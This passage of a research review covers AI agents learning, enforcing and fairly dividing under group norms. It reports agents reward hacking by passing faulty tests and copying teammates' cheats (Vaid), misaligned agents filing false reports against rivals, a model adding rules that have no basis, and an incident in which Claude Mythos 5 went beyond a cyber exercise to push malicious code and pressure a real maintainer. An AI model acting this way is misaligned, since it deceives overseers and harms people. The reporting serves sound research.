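- Theory of Mind records what the newcomer currently believes and is unsure about. It also estimates what each of the other agents takes the rule to be, and whether that agent is teaching or enforcing it, and combines all this into a new guess.

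Direct Edit, the simplest design, followed the rule most often, at 61.4% of the time on average. The language model inside the module mattered just as much. Averaged over the designs, modules running on Gemma 4 31B followed the rule 68.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for Qwen3 8B and 34.5% for GPT-5 nano.

The type of rule also made a large difference. The modules complied 60.8% of the time when a rule required a symbol or a fixed phrase, but only 17.2% of the time when it required an exact count. Some of these failures probably come from difficulty with counting rather than failure to learn the rule. Other failures suggest that the modules had not learned anything very general. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B began its messages with the required invented word 62.0% of the time when that word was "gramblix", but only 1.6% of the time when it was "zorbax".

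The ranking of the four designs is less reliable than it looks because some prompts conflicted with the rules. The Contrastive module's prompt for editing drafts required plain text with no special characters, although many rules required a symbol or an emoji. The Theory of Mind prompts included an instruction to ignore message length, although some rules were about length.

### Knowing that there is a norm to find

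The baseline had a different handicap because its prompt never mentioned that the group might have a rule. It only included an instruction for the newcomer to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others would not engage. The prompts for three of the four modules included an instruction to look for a norm, and the prompt for the fourth, Direct Edit, included one to match the group's patterns. The modules' advantage may therefore come partly from these hints and not from their design.

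In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) measured the effect of such a hint. They showed eight models group chats whose members followed an unstated norm, such as answering yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no", and asked each model to write the next message. Each chat contained two or three examples of the norm and no sanctions for breaking it. Without a hint, Claude Fable 5 followed the norm in 47.4% of the 38 scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 36.8%. When the models were told that a repeated local pattern or norm might be present, these scores rose to 81.6% and 84.2%. GPT-5.5 barely improved, from 34.2% to 36.8%, and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse.

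With 38 scenarios, small differences between models mean little, but the two large gains are hard to attribute to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro also served as the judge, so its own score calls for caution. A human checker agreed with 85 of 100 sampled judgments, and the judge was usually stricter when they disagreed. Winiarek and colleagues also rescored the answers with Claude Opus 4.8 and found the same overall pattern. Some models can infer a local norm from a few examples but often don't unless something prompts them to look for it.

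A hint is not enough in every setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in only 24.0% of NormGym's café episodes, even though the prompt explicitly told it to infer the group's norm. In the chats, the model reads a short text and writes one message, whereas in NormGym the evidence is spread over 200 steps, partly in pictures, and one wrong move in an episode of up to 100 steps counts as failure. A good score in conversation is therefore weak evidence that a model could pick up the norms of a care home.

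### Copying more than the rule

Learning a norm also means leaving out what is not part of it. Wynn and colleagues tested this by giving individual members of the debate community habits that nobody enforced. In one run, the rule was to include a lightning bolt, and the habits were to use a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module described the rule as requiring all four.

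Researchers who study children call copying unnecessary actions over-imitation. In the debates, the modules that followed the rule more often also copied more habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which take the community's refusals into account, copied the habits somewhat less.

Wynn and colleagues then limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet, so that copying them would use up much of the limit. Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply for nearly every module and model, and by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, whereas a selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the rule. Children over-imitate too, but Wynn and colleagues cite research showing that they copy fewer pointless actions when copying has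 a downside.

Li and colleagues found a much milder problem. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the background agents an unrelated habit, such as pausing after every step or always leaving by the same door. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which made a door off limits. For one of these, it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses.

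The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Wynn and colleagues counted every habit that the newcomer copied. Li and colleagues counted violations of the true norm, so a newcomer that needlessly paused after every step could still get a perfect score. Their main experiment also produced many unnecessary rules. In Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% of the stated rules had no basis in the norm, and another 29% repeated the task instructions. When the norm was a queue that had to bend left, the model described it correctly but added an exit route and several areas to avoid. Claude Opus 5 still had the best overall score, since obeying an imaginary rule seldom means breaking a real one. In a care home, such rules would mostly waste time, but one could keep a robot away from a resident who needs help.

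The tasks also differ in their feedback. A red cross in NormGym marks one move by one agent, while a refusal in the debate applies to a whole message, which might have broken the rule in many ways. A newcomer that copies everything gets its answers without learning which part of its message mattered. Some of the modules also lacked the evidence they needed to be selective. Direct Edit and Infer + Edit work from examples of correct behaviour, and Direct Edit's instruction to match the transcripts comes close to an instruction to copy the habits. The Theory of Mind module receives the other agents' messages without the senders' names, which makes it hard to tell one agent's quirk from a rule that both follow.

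GPT-5.6 Sol is also much stronger than the models inside the debate modules, and Li and colleagues tested it only on norms it had already mastered. But greater ability may not prevent over-imitation, because the better rule-followers in the debates copied more. To test this, researchers could run GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate community and record each speaker's name and every refusal.

### From invented communities to real ones

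NormGym and the debate community use only arbitrary norms, so their scores cover only norms that an outsider could not guess. A care robot would do better overall because it could guess some of a real community's norms. It could also ask about them, which neither test allows. Scripted neighbours never explain their behaviour to a newcomer or make allowances for mistakes, as real neighbours might.

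Real communities are harder than NormGym in other ways. Each NormGym episode has a single norm that never changes, and every violation brings an immediate, visible penalty. A model that stops revising its guess about the norm after 50 steps therefore loses little if the guess is right. If the residents changed the norm at step 100, the model might keep following the old one until it was penalized itself.

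The choice of models also limits what the results show. In the debates, the module rewrites whatever Gemma-3 4B drafts, so the newcomer's small size probably affects the exam answers more than the rule-following. But the modules also ran on fairly small models, so their scores are weak evidence of what a module built on a leading model could do. AI companies have released stronger models since Li and colleagues ran their tests, so 55.3% is best read as a figure for autumn 2026 rather than an upper limit.

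## What keeps norms in force when some agents break them?

NormGym's software penalises every violation, but in a care home people have to do it, and that is a cooperation problem in itself. Suppose one resident keeps taking two desserts. Whoever objects has the unpleasant task of scolding a neighbour and risks a quarrel, while those who stay quiet benefit just as much if he stops. Each resident would therefore rather leave the scolding to somebody else, and if they all do, the norm lapses.

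People may dislike wrongdoing enough to punish it even when doing so leaves them worse off. A group may also treat failure to punish as an offence, but then someone has to punish those who fail. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a buyer joins the boycott because staying out would show everyone that collective punishment has stopped working. This reason holds only while buyers expect each other to join, and they have little evidence for that expectation when violations are rare.

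### Arbitrary rules as evidence of enforcement

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that when a group enforces arbitrary norms, this is evidence that it will enforce important ones too. If residents reliably frown at anyone who comes to dinner in slippers, a newcomer can guess, before any theft happens, that they would also react to theft.

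They tested the idea in simulated groups of 100 agents, each of which is permanently either a punisher or a non-punisher. In every period, the simulation pairs the agents at random and makes one the possible victim and the other the bystander. An outsider then breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise, so agents benefit from membership only if more than half of the group are punishers. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses, but still learns what type the bystander is. Punishers lose a small amount in each interaction by signaling their type. Agents who conclude that they don't benefit from membership leave for good.

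The silly interactions are in addition to the important ones. When 90% of interactions are silly, an agent has about ten interactions for every important one, so it gets about ten times as much evidence as it would from the important ones alone.

This evidence matters most when something has made the agents less certain how many members punish violations. In one scenario, 60% of the group were punishers and the agents' best guess was also 60%, but that guess rested on the equivalent of only two observations. Meeting a single non-punisher would lower it to 40%, below the level at which membership is worthwhile. An agent that met ten bystanders, six of them punishers, would still estimate the share at 60%. About three-quarters of the groups in which 90% of interactions involved silly rules lasted through 250 important interactions per agent, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer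 silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived.

Silly rules also helped agents leave a group that was no longer worth belonging to. When the researchers cut the true share of punishers to 40%, groups with many silly rules collapsed first, which spared their members further losses.

But when agents already had good evidence about each other, the extra rules were only a burden. At a signalling cost of 0.02 per interaction, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their members. If 19 of every 20 interactions are silly, a punisher's signalling costs add up to 0.4 for each important interaction, but an important interaction is worth only 0.1 to it on average.

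The simulation also assumes much of what makes silly rules informative. Each agent has one type for all rules, so its reaction to slippers is perfect evidence of its reaction to theft. A real resident may enjoy policing dress and still be too timid to confront a thief. Because the punishers are programmed to punish, the model explains how people can keep track of enforcement but not why they take part in it. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) partly fills this gap. Its agents have to learn both enforcement and compliance by trial and error, and they learn them better when some rules are silly.

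People who break arbitrary rules can also lose their place in a group. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men use only dark feathers on their arrows and smoke every part, including the feathers, over a grill, with no obvious benefit. One man made much longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mocked him, and ethnographers reported that he was the only man who did not socialise with the rest of the village. His arrows may have been a result of his isolation as much as a cause, but the mockery probably didn't help. The simulation leaves out this harm because its rule-breakers are outsiders whose losses aren't counted.

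An agent that joins a group with arbitrary rules should know which ones they are, at least so it can decide which rules to break when it cannot follow them all. A care robot should break a rule against crossing in front of the television if there is a fire. It is less clear whether the robot should enforce arbitrary rules, for example by showing disapproval when someone wears slippers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that if many machines ignored these "silly rules", people might lose evidence about whether their norms still hold. They also ask whether machines that enforced such rules would make them more rigid and change their meaning. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

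### When violators can make accusations

Agents in that simulation never punish an innocent agent, but enforcement in larger groups depends on reports, which can be false. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied what happens when agents who break the rules can also accuse others.

Researchers built three competitive environments that run for 15 rounds. In one, agents market products on social media and simulated users vote for the best posts. In another, chatbot services compete for users' preference. In the third, fishing companies share a lake. The agents receive written norms adapted from real policies, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and may report one another. The researchers built half of the agents to be non-compliant. They trained some of these language models on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments, and gave others prompts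 that push them to win by any means.

At first, any report removed its target immediately. The models trained on bad material broke more norms, and in the marketing and chatbot environments they also filed many false reports against competitors without being trained to. In those two environments, the scheme removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators. It worked better in the fishing environment, where these agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the accurate reports were also self-interested, because a marketer benefits from removing any rival, while a fishing company gains most from removing whoever is overfishing.

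One way to guard against false accusations is to have a small language model check each report before anyone acts on it. False accusers can still try again, however. Removing anyone whose report fails the check deters them, but it punishes an honest mistake as harshly as repeated, deliberate false reports.

Ye and Steinhardt therefore gave each agent a reliability score based on its whole record. Let v be the number of its reports that the checker upheld, f the number it rejected, and k the weight on rejected reports. The score is

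(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)).

Each false report counts more heavily against an agent than the one before. With k = 3, a new agent starts with a score of 0.67. An agent with ten upheld reports and one rejected has a score of 0.75, so an occasional mistake does little damage. An agent with ten of each has a score of 0.07, compared with 0.52 if true and false reports were weighted equally. The checker examines an accused agent only when its accusers' scores add up to at least 0.67. One report from a newcomer is enough, but it would take reports from ten agents with scores of 0.07. False reports reduce the weight of their author's later reports but never get the author removed.

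The table shows how well each scheme separated violators from compliant agents when the non-compliant half were the models trained on bad material. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. A score of 2 means that the scheme removed, on average, about twice the share of violators that random removal would, with the same share of compliant agents removed by mistake.

| | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
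|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false accusers | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability score, equal weights | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score, escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The version with escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent. But when prompts explicitly directed agents to abuse the reporting system in the chatbot environment, removing false accusers worked far better than it did (6.83 against 1.83), because those agents gave themselves away so often. The escalating version is the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of misconduct to expect.

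All of these repairs need a checker that is right most of the time about what the norms forbid. That requirement is reasonable for published advertising rules. In a care home where half the residents think the window seat belongs to one person and half do not, the checker would have to rule for one side. Residents on the other side would file honest reports and have them rejected, and each rejection would make them lose influence a little faster.

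Automatic monitoring could replace peer reports. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) describes a monitoring system with no central observer. It logs interactions, looks for sudden changes in behaviour, traces which agents contributed most to a violation, and adjusts those agents' rewards or decision rules. In 87,480 simulated runs, it reduced violations in 96% of the settings, but the median reduction was only 11.9%, and its effect on inequality was mixed. Alqithami warns that where safety is critical, a mistaken intervention can do almost as much harm as doing nothing.

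### Agents that know the rule and break it

Removing violators does not undo what others learned from watching them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution fails. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish the task. An honest agent had to accept a failed test or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team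 instructions, which explained that the record would label code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The written rule was the same for both groups, but the evidence of what the group accepted was different. This is a problem for methods that learn norms from behaviour and sanctions, because a competent learner that sees the group accept a forbidden act should conclude that the written rule is not the norm in force. Here that conclusion was correct in a narrow sense, but it led agents to do what the rule was meant to prevent.

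The agents may also have cheated because they could see how to do it in the record. No honest solution would pass the faulty test, but a teammate's cheat was working code that passed. Both explanations probably hold. When the record also said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. So approval mattered, but most agents copied the cheat without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

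Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels, and planted one cheater in each network. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. Yet on the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly vanished (39% against 32%). The bad example seems to have influenced agents mainly while it remained in their context.

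Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted. A second warning reduced cheating further. With one cheater and an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

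Some models are also more prone to copying cheats than others. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid mentions another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so these results do not show which company's models are less susceptible overall. All the tasks were programming problems, and nobody knows whether a care robot would copy a colleague's shortcuts in the same way.

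An incident in July 2026 shows a similar gap between recognising harm and refraining from it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it. AISI (2026) reported no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off.

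Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation and added facts to the model's working notes showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they sampled, even though it usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person. Several other models showed the same gap between their answers and their actions. Many of the attacking runs contained no reasoning about harm, so part of the problem may be that a model focused on a task doesn't consider harm. Whatever the cause, a model's answers about right and wrong are poor evidence of what it will do.

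### The case for AI agents as enforcers

Hadfield argues that AI agents should help enforce norms as well as obey them. Much enforcement consists of ordinary people refusing to deal with those who cheat, ignore court orders or mistreat others. If AI agents take over buying and hiring and choose only on price and quality, this pressure weakens, even if the agents themselves obey every norm.

Suppose a shop would gain 30 by cheating but lose 50 if all its customers boycotted it, so it has good reason to stay honest. If AI agents that never boycott come to make up more than 40% of its business, a boycott by everyone else would cost it less than 30, and cheating would become profitable.

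An agent that takes part in a boycott has to know whom to boycott. Hadfield and her co-authors imagine an agent that selects suppliers for a large retailer and learns that one of them may not have paid its taxes. The evidence might be many accusations on social media or a ruling by a lower court, and a community may want agents to treat the two very differently. A human buyer could ask a colleague or a lawyer. Hadfield and her co-authors propose that agents have their own classification institutions to consult, which would respond fast enough for machines to use.

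Some proposals would adapt existing systems. The organisations that certify the identity of websites could also certify that an agent meets standards of behaviour, and ratings like those on shopping sites could record how agents treat the people they deal with. Under a more ambitious proposal, panels drawn from the community, such as citizens' assemblies or juries, would write the standards, supply worked examples for training, and run a service that answers agents' questions as cases arise. The service could refer hard cases to a human jury, or predict what the jury would decide and regularly compare its predictions with real verdicts.

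The experiments give this proposal some support. The normative module that Sarkar and colleagues built helped an agent find out which chieftain its community obeyed. Ye and Steinhardt's checker, a small institution of this kind, improved on immediate removal in all 12 settings. But agents that consult an institution will spread its mistakes as efficiently as its good judgments. The "accepted" label in Vaid's experiments also worked as a classification institution. It was public, clear and consistent, but wrong about one test, and most agents followed it over the written rule.

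### The case against

Most conduct is acceptable, so even an accurate enforcer will accuse many innocent people. Suppose an agent observes 10,000 acts, of which 100 are violations, and flags 95% of the violations and 2% of the acceptable acts. It will flag 95 violations and 198 acceptable acts, so about two-thirds of its sanctions will fall on people who did nothing wrong. Current models may do worse with unfamiliar norms, because they often infer rules that don't exist, as Claude Opus 5 did in NormGym.

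People make such mistakes too, but they seldom all make the same one. A customer whom one shopkeeper wrongly believes to be a thief can go next door, but may have nowhere to go if every shop uses a copy of the same model. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, coordination makes punishment effective whether or not it is deserved, so a shared error is worse than many separate ones.

A robot may also lack the standing to punish. A resident who scolds a neighbour lives under the same norms, has to face that neighbour at breakfast, and can expect a scolding in return, so residents are choosy about what they punish. A robot faces almost none of these constraints and could object to every small breach. Residents who tolerate an occasional reproach from one another may reasonably resent one from a machine that has no stake in the room. Designers could penalize the robot for sanctioning, much as Ye and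 Steinhardt penalized false reports, but this would only limit how often it punishes, without making it a member of the community.

The most serious objection to having machines punish rule-breakers is that ordinary people could lose their power over the rules. As long as punishment depends on their help, they can stop enforcing rules that no longer serve them. If machines can do all the punishing, enforcement needs only the help of whoever controls them. A care home could then keep enforcing a rule that every resident hates. Hadfield herself regards people's refusal to go along with unlawful orders as an important protection against bad government, and a large fleet of obedient enforcers would weaken it.

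Hadfield would reply that the institutions must answer to the community and that agents should enforce only what those institutions classify as wrong. That would help with the objection about power if the community can change the institutions and switch off the enforcement. It would help less with errors in judging what happened, since an agent with perfect rules can still accuse the wrong person.

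An agent can take part in sanctioning by declining to join a violation, warning others, reporting what it saw, withdrawing its own cooperation, or imposing a penalty. The experiments support the milder steps best. Early warnings from honest agents sharply reduced cheating in Vaid's teams, and reports were useful in Ye and Steinhardt's environments once there was a way to check them and track who had been reliable. If the care robot tells the manager about the missing desserts, instead of judging the case itself and refusing to serve the resident, the manager can hear the resident's side before deciding what to do.

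## What counts as a fair division of a shared resource?

Taking two desserts is an offence only if some standard limits how much each resident may have. Economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have defined several standards precisely enough for a program to apply. These standards often produce different divisions, so a designer who wants an agent to divide things fairly still has to choose one.

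### Twelve hours of computing

Suppose two agents, A and B, share a computer with twelve free hours. A finishes one report per hour and B finishes three, and each cares only about how many reports it finishes. These are the main criteria:

- A division among n agents is proportional if each gets at least 1/n of the total value, by its own valuation.
- It is envy-free if nobody prefers another's share to their own.
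- Equal welfare, or equitability, means that everyone gains the same amount.
- Maximin is the rule of choosing the division under which the worst-off agent does best.
- Greatest total is the rule of choosing the largest sum of gains.
- Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the product of everyone's gains, and the rule is to make it as large as possible.

| Hours for A / B | A's reports | B's reports | Total | Product | Rules that lead to this split |
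|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 6 | 6 | 18 | 24 | 108 | Equal hours, Nash welfare |
| 9 / 3 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 81 | Equal welfare, maximin |
| 0 / 12 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 0 | Greatest total |

If A gets h hours, the product is h × 3(12 − h), which is largest when h = 6. B's speed doesn't affect the answer because the 3 multiplies the product for every split equally. The 6/6 split is also the only one that is proportional and envy-free, since an agent with fewer than six hours has less than half and would prefer the other's share.

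Maximizing the total produces the most reports but leaves A with nothing. Equal welfare and maximin protect A, but B finishes three fewer reports for each extra one A finishes. Dividing the hours equally avoids both extremes but produces twelve fewer reports than the maximum, a loss economists call the price of fairness.

Equal welfare and maximin differ when one agent can't use more of the resource. If A has only five reports to write, equal welfare limits B to five as well, and the computer is idle for more than five hours. Maximin allows B to use those spare hours, because this takes nothing from A.

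Some of these rules also depend on the units in which agents measure their gains. Checking for envy avoids this problem because each agent compares shares using only its own values. Equal welfare compares one agent's gain with another's, so rescaling one agent's values can change the result, as Hosseini, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees*. Suppose B starts counting pages instead of reports, at ten pages per report. B's measured gain becomes 30 per hour, and its share under equal welfare drops from three hours to about 23 minutes. If A counts pages while B counts reports, greatest total gives the whole computer to A. Nash welfare gives each agent six hours in every case.

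Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the whole resource is worth the same to everyone. Equal welfare then gives 6/6 here too, but only by ignoring that B works three times as fast. Whether B's speed should count depends on what the agents produce. If each report helped a doctor save a patient, most people would want it to count. If the numbers measured how pleased each agent's user was, it is unclear whether anyone could compare them.

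### Need, desert and prior claim

All these criteria depend only on how much agents value what they get, and leave out how the agents came to want it and what they did beforehand. A may have booked the computer last week (a prior claim), B may have repaired it when it broke (desert), or A may need eight hours to finish a medical report due tonight. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), which compares how people and language models judge divisions, notes that need and merit fall outside the formal criteria it tests.

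People turn to these principles most readily when somebody has to go without. Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It's an Unfair World* (2026) gives the example of King Solomon, who had to decide between two women claiming the same baby. He could not avoid leaving one of them envious, so he tried to find out who deserved the child more.

Need is the easiest of the three to write as a formula. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) defines equality as everyone receiving the same amount, and equity as everyone receiving at least what they need. It applies both definitions to Australia's child care subsidy. Even an equal division requires somebody to decide who the equal parties are. If the government had divided the budget for the last quarter of 2024 equally among families, each would have received about 1,275 Australian dollars a month. If it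 had divided the money equally among children, a family would have received about 896 dollars a month per child, or 1,792 for two children.

The actual subsidy depends on income. It covers 90% of the cost for families earning up to 83,280 dollars a year. The rate falls by one percentage point for every further 5,000 dollars and reaches zero at 533,280. Mendez and Kampik treat this as a measure of need. In their model, a low-income couple with one child can receive up to 1,543 dollars a month.

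Even when need can be measured, there are several recognisable ways to respect it in a shortage. Suppose A needs 4 of the twelve hours and B needs all 12, so they are four hours short. Cutting both by the same number of hours gives A 2 and B 10, while cutting both by the same percentage gives A 3 and B 9. Meeting the smaller need first gives A 4 and B 8.

A designer can fit any of the three principles into a formula by giving some agents more weight. If A's claim counts double under Nash welfare, the split becomes 8/4. But somebody has to choose the weights, for example by deciding that a claim with a booking counts twice as much as one without, and communities differ on such questions.

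### Dividing without envy

If two agents can split a resource anywhere, they can avoid envy with a very old method. One agent cuts the resource into two parts that it values equally, and the other chooses. The cutter gets exactly half by its own valuation, and the chooser gets at least half by its own.

Proportional and envy-free divisions are the same for two agents but not for three. Gasarch (2026), in *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, gives an example in which Alice values her own piece of a cake at 7/18 of the whole, Bob's at 1/18 and Carol's at 10/18. Alice has more than a third, so the division is proportional for her, but she envies Carol. An envy-free division of the whole cake is always proportional, because if no piece is worth more to you than your own, yours is worth at least the average.

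An envy-free division of such a resource always exists, but finding one takes more work than finding a proportional division. Gasarch measures this work by how many times a procedure must ask an agent what a piece is worth or where to cut. For n agents, a proportional division takes on the order of n log n questions. *Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Ye, 2026) proves that an envy-free division takes on the order of n³, and that no deterministic procedure can do fundamentally better. Ten times as many agents would mean about a thousand times as many questions, which might be practical for software agents but would not be for the residents of a care home.

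### Things that cannot be split

Two residents want to watch different programmes on the same television at eight on Thursday. Whoever misses out will envy the other, so no envy-free division exists. They could toss a coin, which gives them equal chances but leaves the loser just as envious. They could also take turns, which in effect divides several Thursdays instead of one.

For dividing several items, researchers use weaker criteria that allow a little envy. Suppose two agents are dividing three computer bookings: a whole night, worth 10 to each agent, and two short slots, worth 1 each.

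A division is envy-free up to one good (EF1) if any envy would disappear after removing some single item from the envied bundle. Giving one agent the night and a slot, and the other agent the remaining slot, is EF1. The second agent values its own slot at 1 and envies a bundle it values at 11, but without the night it would value that bundle at only 1.

A division is envy-free up to any good (EFX) if removing an item from the envied bundle would end the envy, whichever item was removed, even the least valuable. The same division fails this test because the envied bundle is still worth 10 without the slot. To satisfy EFX, the second agent must get both slots. Its bundle is then worth 2 and the other is worth 10, but the other contains only one item, so removing that item ends the envy.

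An agent's maximin share is the most it could guarantee itself if it sorted the items into n bundles and then received the worst one. Here an agent does best by putting the night in one bundle and both slots in the other, so its maximin share is 2. The EFX division, unlike the first, gives both agents at least this much.

| Criterion | Can agents always satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Envy-free | No, not even with two agents and one item |
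| EF1 | Yes |
| EFX, additive values | Yes for up to three agents; open for four or more |
| EFX, overlapping values | No; it can fail with three agents and eight items |
| EFX, chores with additive costs | No; it can fail with any number of agents from four up |
| Maximin share, additive values | No, but everyone can always get at least 10/13 of it |

Values are additive when a bundle is worth the sum of its items. Agents with additive values can reach envy-freeness up to one item (EF1) by taking turns to pick their favourite remaining item. Suppose you pick second and envy the agent who picked first. Each of that agent's later picks comes right after one of yours, so you like the item you took at least as much as the one it took next. You therefore have no envy once you ignore its first pick.

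EFX is much harder to guarantee. Researchers proposed it in 2016, and for a decade nobody knew whether an EFX division always exists. In *EFX Need Not Exist*, Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026) proved that it does not, using a counterexample with three agents and eight items. They first chose preferences over pairs of items that left only one possible pattern for an EFX division, in which one agent holds four items. They then made three of those four so valuable to another agent that it would still be envious if the fourth were removed, and showed that this change created no new EFX division. A computer search found the first version of the counterexample, and the researchers then wrote a proof that people can check by hand.

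In this counterexample, some items partly duplicate others. Access to two databases, for example, is worth less than the sum of their separate values if they share many records. Tools, data and computing time often overlap in this way, so the negative result covers the kinds of things AI agents would share. With three agents and at most seven items, an EFX division always exists.

Whether an EFX allocation of goods always exists is still unknown for four or more agents with additive values. *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) showed that EFX can fail for chores, which are items agents want to avoid. Epoch AI's *Existence of EFX Allocations* treats this as some evidence that a counterexample might exist for goods too. *Complete 0.6477-EFX Allocations in Strongly Polynomial Time* (2026) proves that goods can always be divided so that every agent values its own bundle at least 64.77% as much as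 any other bundle with one item removed. Three agents can always reach EFX, whatever their values, by leaving at most one item unassigned.

It is not always possible to give everyone their full maximin share. *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations* (Heidari, Kaviani and colleagues, 2025) raised the fraction that can be guaranteed from just over 3/4 to 10/13, or about 77%.

Even where an EFX division exists, it may be a poor choice. Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski (2026), in *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX*, describe two agents who both value item a at 2. Only the first wants item b and only the second wants item c, each valued at 1. It makes sense to give b and c to the agents that want them and a to either one. But if EFX must hold after the removal of any item, including unwanted ones, one agent must get a and the other both b and c. The agent with b and c then holds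 an item that it has no use for and the other agent wants.

A division is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Mahabadi and colleagues found a case with four agents and eight items in which every agent wants every item, but no EFX division is Pareto optimal. When values are additive, maximising Nash welfare always gives a division that is both EF1 and Pareto optimal, so it is a good default for an agent handing out indivisible items, provided that nobody has a special need or claim.

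Designers may also want to combine EF1 with a similar relaxation of equal welfare, which requires that inequality disappear after removing one item. Hosseini and colleagues studied the simplest case, where each agent either wants an item or does not, and all agents want the same number of items. With up to seven agents, some division always satisfies both criteria. They also found a case with 113 agents and 341 items where no division does.

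### Several resources at once

Computing jobs need processors and memory in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a rule for sharing a cluster of machines among such jobs.

An obvious approach is to make each user's percentages of all the resources add up to the same total, but this can leave a user worse off than an even split would. Suppose two users share a cluster with 70 processors and 70 GB of memory. The first user's tasks need 2 processors and 2 GB each, and the second's need 1 processor and 2 GB each. Equal totals give the first user 30 processors and 30 GB, enough for 15 tasks. That user could run 17.5 tasks on a private cluster half the size, and so has good reason to leave.

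Dominant resource fairness avoids this. An agent's dominant resource is the one it has the largest share of, and the rule makes these dominant shares equal across agents. In the original example, the cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of agent A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of agent B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, which is 3/9 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors.

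The scheduler always gives the next task to the agent with the smaller dominant share. If A goes first, its share rises to 2/9. B's then rises to 3/9, A's to 4/9, B's to 6/9 and A's to 6/9. All nine processors are now busy. A is running three tasks and B two, and each has a dominant share of 2/3.

Neither agent envies the other. B's 6 processors and 2 GB would let A run only half a task, and A's 3 processors and 12 GB would let B run only one. Each also runs more tasks than it could with half the cluster, which would allow 2.25 for A and 1.5 for B.

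Under dominant resource fairness, adding resources can leave a user with less. If the owner doubles the memory to 36 GB, each of A's tasks takes up a smaller share of it, so A is entitled to run more of them. A then runs 4.5 tasks, and B's total falls from 2 to 1.5. Ghodsi and colleagues note that no rule can prevent such losses if it is also Pareto optimal and guarantees each user at least 1/n of some resource. The rule also ignores what the tasks are for, so a medical analysis and a batch of advertisements count equally.

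### What agents gain by misreporting

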